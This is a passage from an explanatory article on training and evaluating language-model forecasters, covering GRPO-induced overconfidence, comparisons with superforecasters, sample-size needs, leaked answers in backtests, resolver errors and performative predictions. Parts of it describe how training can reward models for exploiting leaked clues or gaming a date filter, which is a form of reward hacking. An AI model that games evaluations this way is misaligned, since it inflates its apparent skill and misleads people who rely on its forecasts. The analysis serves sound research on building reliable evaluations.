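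On 230 events from March to May 2026, the share for which the outcome the model rated most likely was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, and many questions had more than two, so it can't be compared with the scores above. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The researchers also had models forecast from evidence that another version had collected, which showed that training had improved both the search for evidence and the probabilities the model based on it.

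In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a similar set of tools. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's newest model. The researchers present this as beating the frontier, but the difference is tiny, and both models did slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The researchers had deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those to which the market gave a probability between 10% and 90%.

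Training most clearly improved the model's reliability. The untrained model submitted a forecast for 79% of questions, and the trained model did so for nearly all. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model also made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8, because it had learned not to repeat searches that found nothing.

When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the market price, which they had previously hidden, every model's forecasts moved towards the market's, and none reliably beat it. Without the price, the leading models' Brier scores were worse by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small model's by about 0.04, differences several times larger than any effect of training they measured. Comparisons between AI forecasters therefore mean little unless it is clear which of them had access to the market price.

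### AI forecasters and people

In 2025, the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of the best AI systems. By late 2026, the two were close enough that neither of the two main comparisons showed a reliable difference.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of forecasts about events that haven't happened yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records at forecasting. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and xAI and Google DeepMind had systems in the same range. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

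Finding AI systems and superforecasters statistically indistinguishable does not establish that they are equally accurate. The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. The institute has used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, and it planned a new round for fall 2026.

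In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, disputes the finding. It argues that some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, call for sports data rather than judgement about unprecedented events. It also says that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. The firm has a commercial interest in the matter, but Afifi and colleagues' results make that worry reasonable.

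Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which bots and paid professionals forecast the same new questions and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of top bots against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
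|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that if the professionals typically gave that outcome 70%, the bots gave it about 57%. At −0.26, the difference is a fraction of a percentage point. The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, so the professionals' lead is no evidence that they were better.

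The best individual forecasters in the summer were still people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. How well a bot team does depends on which bots are chosen for it. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Some former sceptics now think the gap between language models and the best human forecasters is small. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the models could not compete. He reversed that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. He cautions that such tournaments are not strict head-to-head contests. He attributes much of the agents' success to the amount of research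 they can do. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board.

### What outcome training added

Most of this progress probably came from stronger general models and better search. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the most successful tournament systems combined an off-the-shelf model, such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5, with a way to gather information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Mantic's own system beat most professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup without any fine-tuning. Cassi's system also relies on searching for recent information, and it combines forecasts from several models.

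Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, the software that organizes a model's research and forecasts, improves performance about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but it can't turn a weak model into a leading one. Winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the other bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* added those nine months to Metaculus's trend for general models and estimated that the best AI systems of July 2026 would score about 31 points, compared with 36 for top professionals. That calculation nearly explains the current results without any contribution from outcome training.

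Mantic's experiment shows the separate contributions most clearly because it trained the same model with and without research and tools. Research and tools more than doubled the gain from training, from three points to about seven, and the model trained without them never caught up with the untrained model that had them. Using a better general model helped about as much as training, since Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same as the trained gpt-oss-120b.

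Training gave Mantic's model something to add to the general models' forecasts. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions and added little to each other, while the trained model was about as accurate but made different mistakes.

A few of the leading systems on ForecastBench may rely more on this kind of training. The company Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that it used both commercial models and models it had trained itself, and Lightning Rod reported in July 2026 that its own forecasting model had performed within the superforecasters' range. Neither result shows how much the training contributed.

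None of the experiments trained one of the strongest general models, so they can't show how much such a model would gain. The largest improvements came from models that began barely better than a coin toss, partly because they learned to state sensible probabilities. A model that already does this has less to learn, though Mantic's results suggest it would have more room to improve if given better evidence. For smaller models, the benefit is mainly lower cost. Afifi and colleagues' trained model matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 at about one cent per question, compared with about 24 cents for Opus.

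## One outcome is not a probability

The right forecast for rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6, but it never gets the best score on a single roll. If the die shows a six, a forecast of 1/6 gets a Brier score of 0.69, where lower is better, and a forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0. If it shows anything else, a forecast of 1/6 scores 0.03 and a forecast of 0% scores 0. The right forecast does better only on average, scoring 0.139 against 0.167 for always forecasting 0%. Even over six rolls, there is about a one-in-three chance that no six comes up, in which case always forecasting 0% scores better.

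A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid in one check. An event's outcome also settles what happened, but it is weak evidence about what probability a forecaster should have given. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best on average when they report the probabilities they believe. Whether a model can learn from that average depends on how many outcomes it sees and how the training procedure uses each one.

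### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster can be uncertain because the event itself involves chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because they don't know enough about it (epistemic uncertainty). They could reduce their epistemic uncertainty by finding out more.

Suppose somebody picks one of two dice at random, one with six sides and one with 20, and rolls it. A forecaster who doesn't know which die it is should put the probability of a six at about 11%, the average of 1/6 and 1/20. Looking at the die would change the forecast to 17% or 5%, but it would not show how it will land.

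Most real questions involve both missing information and chance. Before an election, a forecaster can read more polls, but some of what will decide the result hasn't happened yet. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and the candidate loses, the model gets the same reward whether it missed an important article or read everything and was unlucky. Telling these cases apart takes many similar questions, and there may not be many. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US presidential elections, which come once every four years and differ each time.

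Sampling more answers to each question doesn't solve this problem, because GRPO scores every answer in a group against the same outcome. A larger group shows more clearly which forecasts score well against that outcome, but not how likely the outcome was.

### Learning arithmetic from coin flips

It is hard to measure how much this noise costs with real events, because nobody knows their true probabilities. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis posted online in June 2026, used school arithmetic instead. Levy chose word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters then trained with one of three rewards:

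- **True values:** the closer the model came to the correct answer, the higher the reward.
- **Coin flips:** a random draw replaced the correct answer with 100 or 0. If the correct answer was 40, the target was 100 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise 0.
- **Format only:** the model earned a reward for laying out its answer properly, whatever number it gave.

The model trained on true values got about 75% of the problems exactly right, and the one trained on format alone got about 67.5%. Levy repeated the coin-flip training with different random draws. After 512 examples, those models averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The models trained on coin flips therefore usually did worse than the one trained on format alone, whose reward contained no information about the answers.

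Suppose, for example, that the correct answer to a problem is 40 and the model's four attempts are 30, 40, 40 and 45. The attempt of 45 gets the highest reward if the coin flip gives 100, and the attempt of 30 gets it if the flip gives 0, so the two correct attempts never do.

True values beat coin flips by four standard deviations, which is convincing. The evidence that coin flips did harm is weaker, because their average was only one standard deviation below the format-only result, and the thesis gives no spread for that result. The test was also too strict for judging forecasts, since a model that answered 41 instead of 40 would get no credit, although 41% is an excellent forecast for an event with a 40% chance.

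Levy's attempts to train on real outcomes also failed. Levy trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models kept ending up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy concluded that outcomes were too noisy for efficient training at this scale.

In a note dated October 25, 2026, Levy qualified these results. All the outcome-based experiments had used ordinary GRPO, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Other researchers had since found that this division distorts probabilities. Levy regretted not having noticed the problem and wrote that it "weakens the outcome-based results in this thesis".

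Larger experiments show that models can learn from outcomes even when the true probabilities of the events are unknown. Turtel and colleagues improved a model by training it on 10,000 market questions, about 20 times as many examples as in Levy's arithmetic test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions generated from daily news. Its accuracy and calibration improved, and its predictions matched those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

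Levy also thinks that models can probably learn from outcomes, but that true probabilities would make training faster by orders of magnitude. That seems plausible, but for most real events no true probability is available.

### How ordinary GRPO rewards overconfidence

Dividing by the group's standard deviation did no harm in the circle problem because the correct answer was always 33, so the division changed the size of each update but not which answers it reinforced. In forecasting, similar questions have different outcomes, and the division changes how much each outcome counts.

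The earlier example had four forecasts of an interest-rate cut with a true chance of 70%. Their Brier rewards are much more spread out if the bank doesn't cut (a standard deviation of 0.168) than if it does (0.057). The table shows the advantages after dividing by these standard deviations.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the bank cuts | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage at a 70% chance |
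|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 |

The honest forecast of 0.7 had the highest average advantage without the division, but with it 0.9 has the highest, and training slightly discourages 0.7. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalizing confident mistakes heavily, and the division shrinks those large penalties.

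Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that the divided reward favours. Let *q*ₖ be the true probability of outcome *k*, and σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards when *k* happens. The favoured probability of *k* is then proportional to

*q*ₖ / (σₖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing each result by the sum over all outcomes makes the probabilities add up to 1.

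Suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.8. How much the Brier score varies among those forecasts depends on how far they are from the outcome. That distance is 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the two standard deviations have the ratio 0.2 to 0.8. Ignoring ε, the favoured forecast is

(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.8 / 0.2 + 0.2 / 0.8) = 4 / 4.25 ≈ 0.94

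Once the forecasts have moved to 0.94, the same calculation gives about 0.98, so the error compounds. The formula assumes a large group and describes a single moment in training, so it doesn't give a model's exact final forecasts. With more than two outcomes, the division can also spread probability more evenly or move it from one outcome to another.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes an experiment with 10,000 generated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. A very simple model had to learn a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. By the end of training with ordinary GRPO, it predicted 99% for every category whose true rate was above one half and 1% for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards was removed.

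Each question in that experiment had one random answer, like the coin flips in Levy's test. Randomness alone therefore doesn't stop a model from learning probabilities, at least when there are about 500 questions per category.

The same thing happened with a language model and real laboratory data. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in a cell's other genes. On genes held back from training, the model's calibration error was 0.292 when training divided by the spread and 0.036 when it didn't. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because it depends only on which side of 50% each forecast is. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the spread also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec caution that good calibration doesn't show that the model's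 written reasoning treats uncertainty rigorously.

The distortion may explain part of Levy's result. If the correct answer is 40 and the model's attempts cluster around it, the formula gives a favoured answer of about 31. In that case, the coin-flip reward was wrong on average as well as noisy, which could make it worse than no information about the answer. Rerunning the arithmetic test without the division would show how much of the harm came from the coin flips.

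Turtel and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in forecasts of real events. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were either below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. The model's output described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges, though the model produced gibberish more often.

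In the most careful comparison, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division and kept everything else the same. Their multi-outcome Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it is twice the usual score.

| Training | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.731 |
| Brier reward, with division | 0.763 |
| Brier reward, without division | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic reward, with division | 0.779 |
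| Logarithmic reward, without division | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the model's forecasts worse than they were before training. Unusable answers, which received the worst possible score of 2, account for roughly half of the gap between the two models trained on the Brier reward. The model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers in 3,188 attempts, and the other gave three. But the gap between the two models trained on the logarithmic reward was just as large, though they gave about equally few unusable answers. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so a developer who tracked only the share of correct predictions could easily have missed the problem.

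### Several forecasts of one event

Ye and colleagues got 3,965 training tasks out of 1,028 events by having the model forecast each event on several dates. They measured the benefit by training another model on the same events with one date each.

The model trained on several dates had a Brier score of 0.626 and an accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 0.668 and 47.2% for the other model. The benefit was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the event closed, compared with 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

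Forecasting the same event on more dates doesn't reduce the luck in its outcome. If an outsider wins an election, the model is rewarded for overrating the outsider on every date. The additional dates are useful because the model sees a different amount of evidence on each. Early on, it may have only a few vague reports and should stay close to the usual rate for such events. Later, it may have evidence strong enough to justify a confident forecast.

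In one version, the model could take notes and read them on the next date. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than the version without notes. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because they rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved later forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that an outcome is authoritative but reveals little about which search or reasoning step helped.

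### Market prices as a target

Prediction market prices are a less noisy training target than single outcomes. If an event has a true chance of 70% and its market price implies 65%, the price is off by 5 percentage points. The outcome can only be 0% or 100%, so it is off by 70 or 30 points.

After the arithmetic test, Levy trained models to match such prices. The training questions came from the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket markets, and another model provided a short news summary for each. The score was the negative cross-entropy, a form of the logarithmic score that uses the market's probability in place of the outcome, and higher is better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to about −0.42 on average, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62.

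The test also used market prices as the correct answers, so the result shows only that the small model agreed with the market more closely than Claude did, not that it predicted events better. With longer news summaries, Claude improved more than the small models.

Versions of Levy's models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters reached similar scores, which suggests that the summaries they were given also limited their performance. One question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by July 11, 2025. The summary included a false claim that it had, and the model gave a probability of 100%, compared with the market's 0.6%.

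Lee and colleagues analysed when a price is a better target than an outcome. The price is usually better when there are few similar events, because a single outcome is mostly luck, but outcomes are better when there are many, because the luck averages out while any mistake the traders share remains. If a market's price is always five percentage points too low for events with a 70% chance, the average of about 84 independent outcomes is typically as close to 70% as the price is, and the average of more outcomes is typically closer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* gives thin trading, traders who copy one another, and traders' own errors as some reasons why prices can be wrong.

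Training on prices also means that the model is again scored against collective opinion. What the model writes during training can't change the price, but other people can persuade traders of something false, and a model rewarded for matching the price then learns to repeat the mistake. The model also gets a lower reward when it uses evidence that the traders have overlooked.

For a weak forecaster, this may be a reasonable bargain. The market was much more accurate than Turtel and colleagues' best model, so copying it would have been a large improvement. For a forecaster that is already about as good as the market, there is little left to gain. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices together with outcomes, and they describe several ways to do it:

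- **A range between the two.** In one earlier method, if the market said 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.
- **A penalty for straying from the price.** The main reward still depends on the outcome, and the penalty is smaller when few people trade in the market.
- **A later price.** A February price can score a forecast made in December, because it reflects what happened in between. It is also available before the event is settled, which could help with long-range questions.

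All three make the reward less noisy, but only by giving the traders' opinion some weight.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Luck also makes it hard to tell which of two forecasters is better. The usual method is to give both the same questions, subtract one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question, and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s* and there are *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*n*. By the usual 5% standard, an average difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The number of questions at which a difference of *d* reaches that threshold is therefore

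*n* = (1.96 × *s* / *d*)²

For a difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives 39.2², or about 1,540 questions. A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic. On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions, a difference of 0.011 between one of their models and OpenAI's o1 was significant, while a difference of 0.010 for another model was not. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.19.

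Even with 1,540 questions, the test will miss a true difference of 0.01 about half the time, because the measured difference will fall below 0.01 by chance. An 80% chance of detecting it requires replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of questions.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions for a 50% chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
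| 0.05 | 60 | 130 |
| 0.02 | 380 | 780 |
| 0.01 | 1,540 | 3,140 |
| 0.005 | 6,150 | 12,560 |
| 0.002 | 38,400 | 78,500 |

The last row corresponds to the lead that Afifi and colleagues reported over Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions. With the same standard deviation, a difference on that many questions would have to be at least 0.024 to be significant. They also report a wider lead of 0.007 on the 104 questions about which the market was least certain, but the threshold for that subset would be about 0.038.

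Small samples are common in this field. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a test for AI forecasting agents, reports that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power.

The formula applies to independent questions, but many forecasting questions are related. Ye and colleagues' 797 test forecasts concerned only 230 events, and all the forecasts of an event share its outcome. The researchers therefore treated each event as a unit when they calculated the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for their best model's Brier score ran from 0.574 to 0.677, on the scale from 0 to 2.

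Different events can be related too. If one party does unexpectedly well on election night, the same surprise may decide dozens of questions about individual states and seats. A forecaster who happened to favour that party would look good on all of them, even though together they give little more evidence of skill than one question would.

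## Leaked answers, disputed results and forecasts that change events

Scoring a forecaster on more questions reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are a poor test of the forecasts. An outcome is an independent test of a forecast only if the model did not already know the outcome, somebody recorded it correctly, and the forecast did not help to cause it. Each of these conditions can fail, and training can reward a model for exploiting the failure.

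### How answers leak into backtests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to prevent outcomes from leaking to a model during backtesting.

Many forecasting systems let the model search for web pages from before a certain date, but search engines apply such limits unreliably. Publishers update pages without changing the date on them, and an old article can appear beside new comments, advertisements and headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

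Even if every page is authentic and correctly dated, a present-day ranking of search results can also reveal what later turned out to matter. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 ranked pages about US politics highly, although the date had no strong link with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

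A model can sometimes infer the answer from the question alone. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a fair question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model asked this in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because only a "no" could have been confirmed by then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

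Questions written from news articles can also give away their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

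A model's training data may also extend past its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, because its weights cannot contain information from after that date.

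A leaked answer makes a model look better than it is in a test, and in training it also changes what the model learns. Suppose an event happened and the question contains a clue that it did. A model that follows the clue and says 99% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, while a model that ignores it and reasons its way to 70% gets 0.09 (lower is better). GRPO then reinforces looking for clues, which is useless for predicting events that have not happened yet.

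### What OpenForecaster's filters removed

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tests this danger most directly, with its model OpenForecaster. To keep out later edits, the researchers avoided search engines and used Common Crawl News, a public archive of monthly snapshots of news pages. They took 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. One model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the questions, and another, Llama 4 Maverick, checked and edited them.

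| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions about each article | 744,963 |
| Reject questions that the article does not clearly answer or that do not look forward | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or discard questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Remove events from before 2024 | 52,183 |

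One sample question is "Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025?", and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. Each question comes with a short background and rules for resolving it, and either can give the answer away. If the background mentioned a vote on Svyrydenko's appointment, for example, the model could copy her name.

More than 40% of the questions that reached the fourth step contained the exact answer, even though the researchers had told DeepSeek-V3 to avoid this. Llama 4 Maverick replaced the revealing words with general ones, which fixed about 90% of these cases. The researchers found the rest with a plain text search and discarded them.

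They then trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data, with the same training settings each time:

- **30,000 unfiltered questions** made its forecasts worse than before training.
- **30,000 questions without the leaked answers** made them better.
- **10,000 questions that had passed every filter** made them better still, with a third of the data.

The first two versions differ only in whether leaks were removed, which is good evidence that the leaks caused the damage. The researchers think the model learned shortcuts, but they inferred this from the scores. *Curating the Future*, the paper's 2026 conference version, gives the same explanation. The third result is harder to interpret because all 10,000 questions came from Forbes, unlike those in the other versions.

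A text search cannot remove a clue in a question's premise. The Ukraine question reveals that the country was about to get a new prime minister, which a forecaster might not have known a month earlier. News outlets also report some events late, so an article published before an event's supposed date can already contain the outcome. As a precaution, the researchers let the model read only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date.

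Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model can remember outcomes from earlier in its training. A model trained on who won an election has a large hint about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this but mostly teaches short-range forecasting. Training OpenForecaster on questions in date order rather than random order made no notable difference, so the problem may be small when questions cover many unrelated events.

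### Filtering the live web by date

A frozen archive is safe from leaked answers, but it contains only what someone collected. Two systems from 2026 try to give a forecasting model access to the open web as it stood on a chosen date.

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, use a language model to check every search result and page before it reaches the forecaster. The checking model is given the question, the date and the correct answer. It removes anything that states or strongly implies the answer, and anything with a later date. For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester in January 2026, it removed a post-match interview and a headline that gave the score. A date limit alone would not catch pages such as Yahoo Finance's table of past Apple share prices, which has an old date in search indexes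 but keeps gaining new rows.

Chai and colleagues tested five models on 61 past questions, with and without the filter. The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. GLM-5's score, for example, fell from 67.5 to 30.9. About half of each model's apparent skill therefore depended on material that the filter removed.

Some of that material may have been legitimate. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that a filter that is given the answer can withhold a genuine forecast because it was correct. Chai and colleagues' filter withheld a prediction of award nominations that was published two days before they were announced. Such a filter would be risky in training, because if it tends to remove correct predictions more often than wrong ones, a model could earn rewards by predicting the opposite of whatever forecasts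 it finds.

Wang and colleagues use a reviewing model that is given neither the question nor the answer. It checks only whether a page's text was public by the chosen date, and it withholds the page if the timing is unclear. In their experiments it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. The forecaster also searches an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the date. A program ranks the archived pages using word statistics from the same period, which prevents leaks through the ranking. However, a present-day search engine still selects the candidate pages from the live web.

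As a check, Wang and colleagues had the reviewing model re-examine 3,087 pages with more effort. It flagged 14 of them (0.5%) as containing later information that should have kept them from passing. That rate is low for a test with 287 questions, but a model reads far more pages in training, and training reinforces any search that leads to a page revealing the answer.

### When people disagree about what happened

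A resolver has to compare what happened with the wording of the question, and people can disagree about the wording.

In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket that many news outlets described as a suit. Photographs clearly showed what he had worn, but traders disagreed about whether it counted as a suit, and the market eventually resolved to "no". A year later, traders disagreed about a contract that required a "permanent" peace with Iran. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that an interim agreement might not meet that requirement.

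Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the result. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume on disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling results is open to manipulation. Disputed events are still decided by people arguing, which training on outcomes was supposed to avoid. If the wrong side wins, a model can be trained on an incorrect result.

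Questions that will lead to disputes are hard to remove in advance. Wen, Zhou and Huang found that language models could not reliably predict which events would end in a dispute. Once a dispute had begun, models with web access agreed with 89.58% of UMA's final rulings. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the correct answer in these cases is disputed.

### How often automated resolvers are wrong

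Most questions have clearer answers than these, but automated resolvers still get some wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, measured how often this happens. Their resolver uses three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 settles any disagreements among them.

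Bosse and colleagues had an expert forecaster resolve 100 of their 1,499 questions by hand, and the expert found four mistakes. The resolver had recorded one "yes" that should have been "no" and one "no" that should have been "yes". It had also answered two questions that it should have annulled because the required data did not exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Careful checking took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

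Error rates vary widely by subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a single-model resolver from Chainlink Labs that answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. A match has an official score, but the answer to a political question may depend on what counts as an agreement or a resignation.

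### Why random errors still teach something false

It is tempting to assume that a resolver's random mistakes average out over many questions. They do so only for events with a 50% chance. Suppose a resolver records the wrong result in a share *e* of cases, equally often in both directions. If events of some kind have a true chance *q*, the share that it records as "yes" is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q* + *e*(1 − 2*q*)

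| True chance of the event | Recorded as "yes" with 0.3% errors | With 5% errors | With 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 86% | 78% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 94.1% | 84.3% |

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching the recorded results, so more training data brings its forecasts closer to the figures in the table rather than to the true probabilities. Paleka and colleagues likewise note that when some recorded results are wrong, a model can get a better logarithmic score by limiting its forecasts to a narrower range than by reporting the true probability.

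If error rates differ between subjects as much as Chainlink Labs' figures suggest, the model would learn to hedge its forecasts about politics more than those about sports. Its forecasts would still look well calibrated in any test that used the same resolver.

Errors that mostly go one way are worse, because they can affect events at any probability. Bosse and colleagues found one such tendency in their Gemini agents, which alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. A model trained on their verdicts would be rewarded for predicting what a search snippet will contain.

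Adding copies of the same resolver does little to correct errors, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on about 100.

*Future-as-Label* discards uncertain questions, which probably removes many errors but also means the model isn't trained to forecast events with unclear outcomes. A better safeguard would be to have people check a sample from each subject and record the direction of the errors. Two wrong yes-or-no verdicts, one in each direction, are far too few to reveal a bias.

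### Forecasts that change the event

A prediction is performative if making it changes the chance of the predicted event. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, making the failure more likely. The term comes from a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to proper scoring rules when predictions are performative.

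These rules reward honesty on the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but that most later work has not.

Suppose lenders follow an AI system's published forecast of whether a company will go bankrupt this year. A high forecast makes them reluctant to lend, so bankruptcy becomes more likely. Say that if the system announces the probability *p*, the actual chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a self-consistent forecast a fixed point.

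The table splits the expected Brier cost into the same two parts as before, uncertainty and inaccuracy.

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Cost of uncertainty | Cost of inaccuracy | Expected Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | **0.20** |
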